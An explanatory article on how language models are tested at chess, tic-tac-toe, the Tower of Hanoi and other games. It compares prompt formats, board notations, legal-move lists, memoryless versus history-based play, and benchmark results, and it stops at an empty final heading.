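# Single-Move Prompts and Full-Game Play in Tests of Language Models

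## How are language models asked to play games?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Researchers test such models on chess, tic-tac-toe, poker and other games, partly because a game has fixed rules and a result that a computer can check. A second program, called the harness, sends the model a description of the current state of the game as text, or sometimes as an image. The model writes its move in its reply, and the harness finds the move and applies it to the game.

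Differences between harnesses affect models' scores. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini at chess against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The model won 73% of the points in 30 games where it had to ask for the board and a list of legal moves, and 97% in another 30 where the harness supplied both automatically.

The text that the harness sends to the model is the prompt. The prompt and the reply must both fit in the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text it can handle at once. Each exchange with the model is a separate call, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chat program seems to remember a conversation because it sends the whole conversation again with every new message. A harness can do the same with a game, or it can send only the position, meaning everything about the current state of the game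 that determines what can happen next under the rules. In that case the prompt leaves out the history, which includes the earlier moves and what the model wrote when it chose them.

Even when asked for a single move, reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and it can be long. Kolasani and colleagues counted models' output in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At its high-effort setting, o4-mini wrote about 5,700 tokens per move, while the older GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about eight. Designers limit how much models can write. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a competition in which models play chess against each other, allowed reasoning models 16,384 tokens per reply and other models 4,096. In its Bullet mode, the harness rejects any reply that contains reasoning. Reasoning from one call is not available in the next unless the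 harness copies it into the new prompt.

### The four formats

One tic-tac-toe position is enough to show the main ways of setting up a test. Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, use this one in a sample prompt:

```
X X .
. O .
. X O
```

It is O's turn, and X threatens to complete the top row. O's only good move is the top right corner. It blocks the row and creates two threats, one down the right-hand column and one along the diagonal, and X cannot stop both.

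In an *isolated-position test*, the prompt contains the rules, this grid and a request for O's next move. The harness compares the reply with the known best move, marks it right or wrong, and does not continue the game.

*Memoryless play* can start from the same prompt, but the harness then puts the model's O on the board, gets X's reply (say, bottom left) and calls the model again with a prompt that shows only the new grid. The model has to spot that one more O completes the right-hand column. The prompt doesn't show that the model's own last move set this up.

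In *play with history*, each prompt includes the earlier moves of the game. It may simply list them, as in "X top left, O centre, X bottom middle, O bottom right, X top middle", or it may include the whole conversation, sometimes with the model's earlier reasoning. The prompt may or may not show the grid. Without it, the model has to work out the current position from the moves, a task known as state tracking.

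In *whole-solution output*, the model writes every move in one response and gets no feedback between moves. This format suits tic-tac-toe poorly because O's second move depends on what X does. The model would have to write a conditional plan: top right, then middle right if X takes the bottom left corner, and otherwise bottom left. The format suits puzzles without an opponent, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution has seven moves, and the model writes all seven before any program checks the first.

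People use the phrase "full trajectory" for two very different tasks, which causes confusion. In whole-solution output, the model must produce the full sequence of moves and track the position through moves that nobody has checked. In play with history, the prompt contains the full sequence of moves already played, all of which the harness has accepted.

### Four choices inside the formats

Each format combines decisions that a designer could make separately:

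- how many moves the model gives per call;
- what the harness carries from one call to the next;
- whether the harness or the model keeps the position up to date;
- whether the score is for single moves or for finished games.

Tests often change several of these at once, which makes it impossible to tell which change affected the score. Suppose a model fails to write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution but succeeds when it gives one move at a time and the harness shows it the pegs before each move. The model may have improved because it had to write less per call or because it no longer had to keep track of the pegs itself.

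Liu and colleagues combine these choices in several ways. In their Blindfold mode, the model gives one move per call, but the prompt is the conversation so far and contains no board, so the model has to keep track of the position itself. In their move-selection task, an isolated-position test, the model gets a position and names a move, which the chess engine Stockfish judges. They also ran this task in Blindfold form, replacing the board with a conversation that averaged 47 turns, so an isolated test can include a long history. For chess puzzles, their harness shows the current board before each move but counts a puzzle as solved only if every move in the sequence is correct.

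A test can score both individual moves and whole games. Kolasani and colleagues count wins, draws and losses, and they also use Stockfish to evaluate each move and measure how often the model blunders.

### How a prompt describes a position

Chess has two standard notations that suit different formats. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) records a position in one line. After White opens by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, the FEN that Kolasani and colleagues give as an example is:

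```
rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/6P1/8/PPPPPP1P/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1
```

The long first field lists the pieces row by row, starting from Black's side. Lowercase letters are Black's pieces, capitals are White's, and digits count empty squares. The "b" means Black moves next. "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player loses the right to do it once the king has moved. The dash means no pawn can be taken *en passant*, a capture available only on the turn right after a pawn advances two squares. The last two fields give the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move.

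PGN (Portable Game Notation) records a game as a list of its moves. For the same position, the list is "1. g4". Forty moves later it would hold some eighty entries, and a reader would have to replay them all to see where the pieces stand. The FEN would be about as long as before. Liu and colleagues chose FEN because PGN does not directly show the arrangement of the pieces.

Many harnesses draw the board instead, which can omit information about the position. The standard board in LLM CHESS uses chess symbols and does not record castling rights. The list of legal moves makes up for this, and Kolasani and colleagues switched to FEN when they removed the list for one experiment. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which models play eight games against older game-playing programs, records such details in a code for each piece. For example, PWF1 is a white pawn that has moved before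 but did not advance two squares last turn. Simpler games need less detail. Topsakal and colleagues described the same grids in three ways: as a list of occupied cells, as a drawing made of letters and as an image.

### Legal moves and second attempts

Language models often propose illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that such moves accounted for 78% of losses by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash in a chess competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Test designers who want to measure strategy have a reason to prevent these losses, and there are two common ways to do so.

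Some prompts list the legal moves. The effect of doing so depends on the model. In the move-selection task of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave a legal move in 97.5% of positions with the list and 71.6% without it. For OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, the figures were 99.6% and 98.0%, and its choices were about as good either way. Kolasani and colleagues include the list because most of the models they tested could not play consistently without it, and the scores would have bunched together at the bottom. Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness* instead tells people who write harnesses to leave the list out, on the grounds that a model will pick from it mechanically instead of reasoning about the position. In checkers, where a player who can capture must do so, finding the legal moves is also part of the difficulty.

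The other way to handle an illegal move is to let the model try again. Topsakal and colleagues repeat the prompt with the rejected move and the reason for the rejection, and they disqualify a player after more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or fifteen in Gomoku (five in a row on a larger board). Liu and colleagues allow five retries before the model forfeits the game. The harness in Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, written for Kaggle's contests, can repeat the prompt unchanged, add a notice that the move was illegal, or explain which rule it broke. Retries that mention the failed attempt give the model a little memory within a single move, even where the harness passes nothing from one move to the next.

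The harness also has to identify which words in a reply are the move, and it can get this badly wrong. When some harnesses found no properly formatted answer, they searched the model's reasoning for any legal move and played that. According to Kaggle, this happened 7,477 times in the archive of one game and affected 74% of the matches. In these cases, the harness almost always played a move that the model had considered and rejected.

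### The LLM CHESS protocol

The main example of memoryless play is the protocol that Kolasani and colleagues published in December 2025. The harness opens a new conversation for each move. The first message tells the model that it is a professional chess player, which colour it is playing and that it is its turn. The message does not show the board, but it offers three actions: get the current board, list the legal moves or make a move. In the sample conversation, the model asks for the board, then the legal moves, and then advances its king's pawn, which takes three turns of conversation.

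A conversation can run to ten turns, and the model has three attempts per turn to name a valid action. If it runs out of turns or attempts, it loses the game. Once it makes a legal move, the harness closes the conversation, gets the opponent's move and starts a new conversation with the same first message. The new conversation contains none of the earlier moves or the model's earlier reasoning. Within a conversation, the model can see everything so far, including its own failed attempts. A game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

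Kolasani and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the history. The first is that the chess engine Stockfish can find the best move from the board alone, and they think it useful to test language models under the same constraint if the models are to reach the level of other chess programs. The comparison is imperfect, because an engine searches a vast number of continuations afresh at every move and so has little use for a record of its earlier analysis. A language model has only what it can work out in its reply, and a record of its earlier reasoning might save it some of that work.

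They also left out the history for a practical reason. In early trials it made the prompts long, and some models then had more trouble following the instructions. This may not hold for later models. They report that results improved, though not drastically, when they put the earlier moves back in for two models.

They also argue that the format still requires long-term planning, because a model has to consider how each move will affect later positions. Good chess does require this, but any plan the model forms is lost when the conversation ends, so on the next move it has to find the plan again from the board.

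### Other benchmarks by format

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its format, and its general description sometimes is too. Liu and colleagues write in their overview that models move "based solely on the current chessboard state". In their experiments, however, models play with a short history. The prompt includes the latest ten moves, because without them too many games ended in draws by repetition.

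Other benchmarks change format from game to game. *Board Game Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) uses OpenSpiel, a Google DeepMind game library that tracks the position and checks the moves. Its basic prompt gives the board, the move number and the legal moves. For Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game, it adds the player's hidden card and the betting so far. Similarly, Li and colleagues' prompts for five board games show only the current position, while those for Texas Hold'em, Mahjong and the Chinese card game Fight the Landlord include a record of the players' public actions.

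Kaggle's Game Arena scores whole games. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google's announcement of the project, describes rankings based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. For the original harness, Google DeepMind required prompts to include only the position and the name of the player to move, and made the move history and the legal moves optional. Kaggle's newer instructions require each prompt to contain the rules, the current position and the earlier moves. To supply the earlier moves, the harness keeps a list of the model's own past moves, without the reasoning behind them. By default, the model gets two calls in total to produce a legal move.

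None of these benchmarks uses whole-solution output.

| Benchmark | Position in the prompt | Earlier moves in the prompt | Legal moves listed | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS (Kolasani and colleagues) | On request | None | On request | Memoryless play |
| Grid-game competitions (Topsakal and colleagues) | Yes | None | No | Memoryless play |
| Board Game Arena (Cipolina-Kun and colleagues) | Yes | In some games, such as Kuhn poker | Yes | Memoryless play or play with history, by game |
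| ChessArena, main modes (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, as FEN | Latest ten | Optional | Play with history |
| ChessArena, Blindfold mode | No | All, as a conversation | Optional | Play with history |
| ChessArena, move selection | Yes, except in Blindfold form | All, in Blindfold form | Optional | Isolated-position test |
| BotzoneBench, board games (Li and colleagues) | Yes | None | Yes, except in Gomoku | Memoryless play |
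| BotzoneBench, card and tile games | The part the player can see | Public actions | Yes | Play with history |
| Game Arena, current instructions (Kaggle) | Yes | The model's own | No, with rare exceptions | Play with history |

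## When is the current position all a player needs?

Kolasani and colleagues left earlier moves out of their prompts partly because a chess engine does not need them. In the mathematics of sequential decisions, a player who knows the full current position can, in many games, play as well as possible without knowing how it arose. This result supports their choice only in part, because chess tests only partly meet its conditions.

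### Markov decision processes

The result is easiest to see with a single player. In a Markov decision process, a player observes a state *s*, chooses an action *a*, receives a reward *R(s, a)* and moves to a new state *s′*. Chance may affect which state comes next, so each possible next state has a probability, *P(s′ | s, a)*. In the Tower of Hanoi, a state is an arrangement of the discs, an action is a legal move, and the next state does not depend on chance. If every move has a reward of −1, the shortest solution has the highest total reward.

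What makes the process "Markov" is the following property, which Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, apply to chess:

```
P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t, s_t-1, a_t-1, ..., s_0, a_0) = P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)
```

Once the player knows the current state and action, information about earlier ones does not improve the prediction of what comes next.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history. A standard result, going back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, is that some policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as every policy that uses the history. The simplest version assumes finitely many states and actions, and later rewards that count slightly less than earlier ones.

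To see why, suppose that two different histories lead to the same state. From there, the same actions are available, with the same chances and the same rewards. Any plan that works after one history works equally well after the other, so the best total the player can expect is the same. Call it *V(s)*. It satisfies

```
V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + g * (sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) * V(s')) ]
```

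where *g*, a number just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A player who always picks an action that reaches this maximum achieves *V(s)*, and needs only the current state to do so.

The discount *g* also rules out needless delay. Suppose a puzzle gives one point for the solution and has no penalty for moves and no discount. Every position from which the player can still reach the solution is then worth exactly one point, so a player who picks any move that keeps this value might never solve it. Some policy based on the position alone still solves the puzzle, but the player has to choose moves that make progress.

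### Adding an opponent

In chess and tic-tac-toe, both players see everything and chance plays no part. If such a game must end after a limited number of moves, one can find the value of every position by working backwards from the finished games. This is called backward induction, and Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, applies it to games with clocks. Without the clocks, the rule is:

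```
game over:         V(s) = the result
player's turn:     V(s) = the highest V(s') one move later
opponent's turn:   V(s) = the lowest V(s') one move later
```

Again, the history drops out because two games that reach the same position have the same possible continuations.

The value is the result that the player can guarantee against any opponent, which may be well below what the player could get against a weak one. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw under best play, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Some are better than others against an opponent who tends to overlook diagonals, and the earlier moves may be the only evidence of that habit. If the player already knew the opponent's habits, and those habits depended only on the position, the opponent would be part of the environment and the single-player result would apply.

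Seeing the earlier moves matters in LLM CHESS because the opponent plays at random. A model that saw a run of senseless moves could conclude that it was safe to take risks, while a model that sees only the board has much less evidence of how its opponent plays.

Backward induction on positions also requires that neither player has hidden information, which rules out most card games.

### What a displayed board leaves out

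The theory concerns the full position, and a picture of the board often shows less. If a king moves forward and later moves back, the board may look the same as before, but the player has lost the right to castle. The table compares a FEN with the default board in LLM CHESS.

| Part of the position | In a FEN | On the default board | What the list of legal moves adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces stand | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
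| Castling rights | Yes | No | Shows castling if the model can do it this turn |
| *En passant* capture | Yes | No | Shows the capture if it is legal |
| Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Number of the current move | Yes | No | Nothing |
| How often each position has occurred | No | No | Nothing |

The list of legal moves only partly makes up for the missing castling rights. If a bishop still stands between the king and rook, castling is not on the list, and the model cannot tell whether moving the bishop would make it possible. The list also doesn't show the opponent's castling rights. In LLM CHESS, a model can get the missing details if it proposes an illegal move, because the error message includes the FEN.

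The two counters matter because the game can end when either reaches a limit. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and after seventy-five the draw is automatic. The move number shows how close a game in LLM CHESS is to its 100-move limit. A winning player close to either limit needs to hurry, but the default board shows neither counter.

### Draws by repetition

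A FEN does not contain the information needed to apply the repetition rule. Under the rules of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the game ends automatically at the fifth. LLM CHESS and ChessArena both apply the automatic rule. Two positions count as the same if the pieces, the player to move and the castling and *en passant* rights all match, even if the counters in their FENs differ.

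FIDE's definition of "position" is too narrow for the theory. The state must contain everything that affects how the game can continue, including how often each FIDE position has already occurred. This record only has to go back to the last capture or pawn move, because no arrangement from before it can return.

Human players rarely draw by repetition. *UniMaia*, a 2026 paper on human-like chess play, reports that of 711,960 games played on the website Lichess in March 2014, 0.8% ended by threefold repetition and 0.09% by fivefold. But these players could remember their games, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a player without memory would draw this way.

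Programs that choose moves from the position alone can let a winning position end in a draw by repetition. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes one such program, SOLIS, which did this against Stockfish. An alert opponent can cause such a draw on purpose, for instance by giving check repeatedly.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the same problem with a neural network that scores moves from a FEN. The network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on Lichess, so a player can be very strong without the game's history. To avoid repetitions, the researchers added a check outside the network that resets the predicted chance of winning to 50% if a move would complete a threefold repetition. The check looks only one move ahead, so an opponent can still force the network into a repetition.

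Junkin and Nathanson conclude from the repetition rule that the best policy in chess depends on the whole sequence of positions. Seven proves, however, that a player who can force a win can choose each move from the FIDE position alone and win without any FIDE position occurring twice.

The proof uses the count of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. If a player can force a win when the count is 20, the same moves win when it is 10, because more moves remain before the draw. So each winning position *P* has a highest count, *H(P)*, at which the player can still force a win. The player always chooses a move that would win even at that count.

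Suppose either side makes a move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move, leading to a position *Q*. The count goes up by one and the win must still be there, so *H(Q)* is at least *H(P)* + 1. A position can return only through a series of such moves, and *H* rises with each of them. If *P* came back, *H(P)* would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that the player follows this strategy from the start. If the player has already shuffled pieces back and forth, the only winning route may lead through a position that has occurred twice, and then the history matters.

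The proof also relies on a measure of progress, which the network of Ruoss and colleagues lacked. They had trained it to give every forced checkmate the same score of 100%. In one game, it could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five, and on the next turn it might have switched to another plan. It sometimes drew or even lost games in which it had an overwhelming advantage. They addressed this by having Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win. A record of its plan would have helped the network, but so would a score that favoured quicker mates, which requires no game history.

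### The previous move in the Tower of Hanoi

A player may have all the necessary information and still be unable to use it. A PGN contains everything in a FEN, plus the game's history. Yet when Junkin and Nathanson trained two networks of the same size, the one given FENs chose Stockfish's top move more than 60% of the time, while the one given PGNs chose it only 40% of the time. The networks' training data also differed in other ways, so the notation may not explain the whole gap.

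In the Tower of Hanoi, knowing the previous move can make the next one easier to choose. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the puzzle with twenty discs, using separate calls for each move. They gave the model a well-known rule for an even number of discs. If the last move did not involve the smallest disc, the model moves that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move with another disc.

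Meyerson and colleagues write that the model needs to know only the strategy and the arrangement of the discs. But this strategy also depends on the previous move, so they put that in each prompt. Here is one of the positions from their run, with the top disc of each peg on the right:

```
Peg 0:  6 5 4 1
Peg 1:  17 16 7 2
Peg 2:  20 19 18 15 14 13 12 11 10 9 8 3
```

The previous move took disc 2 from peg 2 to peg 1, so the rule now sends disc 1 clockwise to peg 1. Without the line about the previous move, the rule would allow one other move, putting disc 2 back on top of disc 3, which would undo the move just made.

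In principle, the current position is enough to determine the next move. A shortest solution never visits the same position twice, because cutting out the moves between the two visits would make it shorter. Each position on it therefore has exactly one next move. To find that move without knowing the previous one, a player can start with the largest disc, whose target is peg 2. If the disc is already there, the next smaller disc has the same target. If not, the smaller discs have to get out of its way, so the next disc's target is the peg that is neither the larger disc's current peg nor its target. The player repeats this step down to disc 1, then moves the smallest disc that is not on its target.

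In the example, discs 17, 16, 7, 3 and 1 are off their targets. Disc 1 comes last and its target is peg 1, so this method gives the same move as the rule. However, it takes twenty checks, each depending on the ones before. If the prompt includes the previous move, the model only has to see whether disc 1 moved last. The extra line adds no information a perfect player would need, but it makes the model's task much easier.

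### Loops and temperature

In a single-player puzzle, a player without memory can get stuck in a loop. Suppose the player is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same move in the same position. If the position after move 12 is the same as after move 5, then the position after move 13 is the same as after move 6, and so on. The player repeats the same seven moves forever and never solves the puzzle, because the puzzle would have ended if any position in the loop were the solution.

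The number of positions in a puzzle limits how many moves a deterministic, memoryless player can take to solve it. The Tower of Hanoi with three discs has 27 positions, so a player of this kind that has not solved it after 26 moves never will. With twenty discs, there are about 3.5 billion positions, and the limit is of little practical use.

Strictly, the argument holds only if the whole prompt repeats. A FEN includes the move number, so a chess prompt with one is never exactly the same twice, although the model may well give the same answer. With the default board in LLM CHESS, prompts can be identical.

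If the prompt includes the previous move, a loop requires both the position and that move to recur, which can easily happen. Suppose a player starts with two discs on peg 0 and wrongly moves disc 1 to peg 2 instead of peg 1. If it then follows the alternating rule perfectly, it returns to the same position every six moves and never solves the puzzle. Each time, it passes through the position it should have reached with its first move. A player that worked out the next move from the position alone would solve the puzzle from there. Including the previous move does harm in this case because the rule works only if all the earlier moves were correct.

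In a two-player game, play loops only if the opponent repeats its moves too. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2018), a study of a chess variant with hidden pieces, used a bot that could see the whole board and always played Stockfish's best move. The paper reports that two copies of this bot could play each other forever, so its games had to include the usual draw rules. The bot chose at random between equally good moves, but this doesn't prevent a loop when one move scores higher than the rest.

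A player can escape a loop in two simple ways. It can record the positions it has visited and avoid them, which amounts to having some history, or it can choose moves with some randomness. If it has a 5% chance of leaving the loop on each lap, it will need twenty laps on average.

For a language model, the randomness depends largely on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token. At a temperature *T* above zero, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/*T*. If one token is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 1,500 times as likely at 0.3, the default of Kolasani and colleagues, and about 59,000 times as likely at 0.2, which Liu and colleagues used.

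Even at these settings, a model that reasons before it moves can choose a different move, because it generates many tokens and a small difference early on can change its conclusion. If the move depended on a single token, there would be almost no chance of this. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 Hanoi steps at a temperature of 0.1, no step had an error in both runs.

A temperature of zero is therefore reasonable for isolated positions, where it makes results easier to reproduce. When a model plays through a puzzle without memory of earlier moves, however, a temperature of zero can make it repeat the same moves forever once a position recurs, even if it would play well from every other position. A higher temperature can break the loop but may lead to more bad moves. Test designers cannot always adjust the temperature, because OpenAI's reasoning models do not accept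 that setting.

### Players that are not perfect

The theory shows that an optimal policy can choose moves without the game's history, but this doesn't guarantee that a language model, which plays imperfectly, will play as well without the history as with it.

In Seven's model of games with clocks, players analyse the game while the clock runs, and their analysis determines which moves they can make. If every legal move is available from the start, the analysis does not affect the value of a position. Otherwise, the same position with the same time on the clocks can have different values, depending on how much analysis the players have kept. A language model is closer to the second case, because without its earlier reasoning it may fail to find a strong plan that it found one move before.

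Including the earlier moves can also lower a model's score, though results so far are mixed. When Kolasani and colleagues added the earlier moves to their usual set-up, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random opponent rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and o4-mini's from 73.3% to 76.7%. When the harness also supplied the board and the legal moves automatically, adding the history lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 71.7% to 66.7% and o4-mini's from 96.7% to 95.0%. Each figure comes from only 30 games, so chance could account for any of these differences.

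The format of the move history may matter as much as whether the prompt includes it. Liu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's top three moves when the prompt did not list the legal moves. It did so in 28.4% of positions without any history. The figure fell to 26.2% when the prompt gave the earlier moves as a plain list of starting and finishing squares, but rose to 34.5% when it gave the same moves in PGN. A perfect player would have gained nothing from either version. Liu and colleagues suggest that PGN helped because it was more common in the model's training data.

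## What changes when the model is given the board instead of having to track it?

A model that gets only a list of moves has to work out where the pieces stand. Take this opening:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Ba4 Nf6 5. O-O Nxe4
```

One of White's rooks now stands on f1 because White castled ("O-O"), although no move names that square. White's e-pawn has been captured, and only the "x" in Black's last move shows this. Twenty-three of the 32 pieces have not moved, so they don't appear in the list.

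Many benchmarks instead use UCI (Universal Chess Interface), the format chess engines use, which writes moves as pairs of squares, such as g1f3 for White's first knight move. It shows where a piece came from but not which piece it was, and it doesn't mark captures. In either notation, a reader who overlooks the capture on e4 will think the captured pawn is still there, and may choose later moves because of it.

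### Writing out the position

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues tested state tracking without asking the model any questions. They trained networks on games in UCI format, then gave a network the start of a game followed by a single square, such as f1. The network should then write a square that the piece on f1 can legally reach. To do this consistently, it must have tracked which piece is on f1 and what is in the way. With enough training games, the networks were highly accurate, but their accuracy fell significantly when the researchers limited how much of the earlier game the networks could use.

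These networks were trained only on chess. Later tests ask general language models to write out the position. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 a FEN and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting FEN. None of the models got a single answer right.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) sets a harder version of the same task. Its 3,500 chess questions include 300 on state tracking, which start from a position at least 30 half-moves into a real game. A third add one to five half-moves, a third add six to ten, and a third add eleven to fifteen. The answer must match the correct FEN exactly.

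These 300 questions belong to a group of 1,100 about the basic rules. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on answered 97% of that group correctly, making about 33 errors. Even if all of those errors had been on the 300 state-tracking questions, the model would have answered 89% of the 300 correctly. A strong model in 2025 could therefore usually follow a game for fifteen half-moves.

Liu and colleagues asked two reasoning models to rebuild the board from the long conversations that whole games produce in their Blindfold mode. In 100 attempts, DeepSeek-R1 got the position right five times and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking once.

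Both models are very good at reading a board. Given a FEN and a square, they identified the piece on that square in all 200 questions and listed nearly all its legal moves. They had difficulty building the board from the moves.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Many answers had the wrong move number at the end of the FEN, which would make an answer wrong even if every piece were in place. But some attempts failed completely. In one response, Doubao began to list White's knight moves and then wrote the same two, f7h8 and h8f7, over and over.

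### Choosing a move without the board

A player can often find a legal move without knowing the whole position, so failing to rebuild the board doesn't necessarily ruin the model's play. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on play by running their move-selection task on the same 1,000 positions twice, once with a FEN and once in Blindfold form. The table shows the results when neither prompt listed the legal moves. A "top-three move" is one of the three moves Stockfish ranks highest.

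| Model | Reasoning model | Legal moves, with FEN | Legal moves, without board | Top-three moves, with FEN | Top-three moves, without board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
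| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 63.7% | 66.0% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |

All four reasoning models did much worse without the board. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao chose a top-three move less often than a player who picks legal moves at random, who does so 14.8% of the time. The non-reasoning models made at least as many legal moves without the board as with it, and only GPT-4.1 among them chose clearly worse moves.

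The models' replies help explain this. The reasoning models tried to rebuild the board, and they failed more often as games got longer. DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after conversations of 72 messages on average, and its illegal ones after 112. For o3 the averages were 88 and 129. For GPT-4.1 both averages were 94, so game length made no difference.

GPT-4.1 mostly avoided tracking the board by moving the same piece again. In one example, its side had just moved a bishop from f1 to h3, and it answered with h3e6 without any analysis. Because the last move shows where the piece now stands, this shortcut often gives a legal move, though not necessarily a good one. In the same position, Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out where only a few important pieces stood, including the enemy king, and chose a move that attacked the king.

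A list of legal moves makes up for much of the missing board. If the list contains e2e4, for example, the player must have a piece on e2. When both prompts included the list, removing the board lowered Doubao's share of top-three moves only from 39.1% to 32.1%. In whole games, removing the board lowered its rating from 1743 to 1276 without the list, but only from 1830 to 1687 with it. A test that hides the board but lists the legal moves is therefore a much weaker test of state tracking than one that provides neither.

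### Boards that are hard to read

Even when the prompt contains the position, the model has to decode it. To find the king's square in the FEN row "r4r1k", for example, it has to count across the row, including the empty squares that the digits stand for.

Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, even though the prompt contained the FEN. When they added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts for two weaker models, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. One of the benchmark's 50 tasks is to write out exactly this list, but that task makes up less than 3% of the questions, so it can't account for the whole gain.

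How the harness draws the board can also affect whole games. Kolasani and colleagues replaced the usual chess symbols with letters in one experiment and with a FEN in another, again with 30 games against the random opponent. At its low-effort setting, o4-mini scored 73.3% with symbols, 88.3% with letters and 95.0% with a FEN. A FEN contains information that the symbols lack, but the letters do not, so the drawing itself seems to matter. Grok 3 Mini, however, scored between 61% and 64% with all three.

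Switching to a FEN improved o4-mini's performance by about 22 percentage points, while adding the entire history to the usual set-up improved it by about three. If an experiment changes both the history and how the harness shows the board, researchers could easily attribute an effect of the board to the history.

### Adding earlier moves when the board is available

To measure the effect of history alone, an experiment has to keep the board available and change only whether the prompt includes the earlier moves. Kolasani and colleagues did this both in their usual set-up, with the board on request, and with the board and the legal moves supplied. The differences are easier to judge as points out of 30, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

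| Model | Set-up | Without history | With history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | Board on request | 18.5 (61.7%) | 22.5 (75.0%) | +4 |
| o4-mini | Board on request | 22 (73.3%) | 23 (76.7%) | +1 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Board supplied | 21.5 (71.7%) | 20 (66.7%) | −1.5 |
| o4-mini | Board supplied | 29 (96.7%) | 28.5 (95.0%) | −0.5 |

The last change amounts to one draw instead of a win. In games like these, where a model that fails to win nearly always draws, the scores from two sets of 30 games must differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The threshold is lower for scores near 100%, but o4-mini's loss of less than two points is far below even that. Confirming a gain as small as o4-mini's three points would take at least 400 games with history and 400 without.

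Only Grok 3 Mini's gain of 13 points reaches the threshold, and only just. A longer run provides some further evidence that the gain is real. Over 52 games without history, the model scored 58.7%, slightly less than in the original 30 games. Measured against that score, the gain is 16 points, which chance would rarely produce.

#### Fewer blunders, similar scores

The effect on blunders is clearer. Kolasani and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluation, by at least 30 percentage points. When the models could request the board, adding the history cut o4-mini's blunders from 11.2% of its moves to 1.6%, or to about one-seventh of the earlier rate. This is a drop of 9.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as 9.6%. Grok 3 Mini's rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. A game can last 100 moves, so these rates rest on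 far more observations than the scores do, and such large drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

o4-mini's score hardly changed partly because a random opponent rarely takes advantage of a blunder. In a longer run of 74 games without history, o4-mini lost only once. Most of the points it dropped came from games it failed to finish: 28% reached the 100-move limit and 18% ended in stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. A model that moves its pieces around aimlessly in a winning position may commit no blunders by this measure and still reach the move limit.

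The move history may have helped partly because the board was not always in view. In this set-up, the prompt includes the earlier moves from the start, but the board appears only if the model requests it. A model that moved without requesting the board would still have had at least some information about the position. This would also explain why the scores didn't rise when the harness supplied the board. But Kolasani and colleagues give blunder rates only for the set-up with the board on request, so the history might also have reduced blunders when the board was supplied.

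#### The notation of the history

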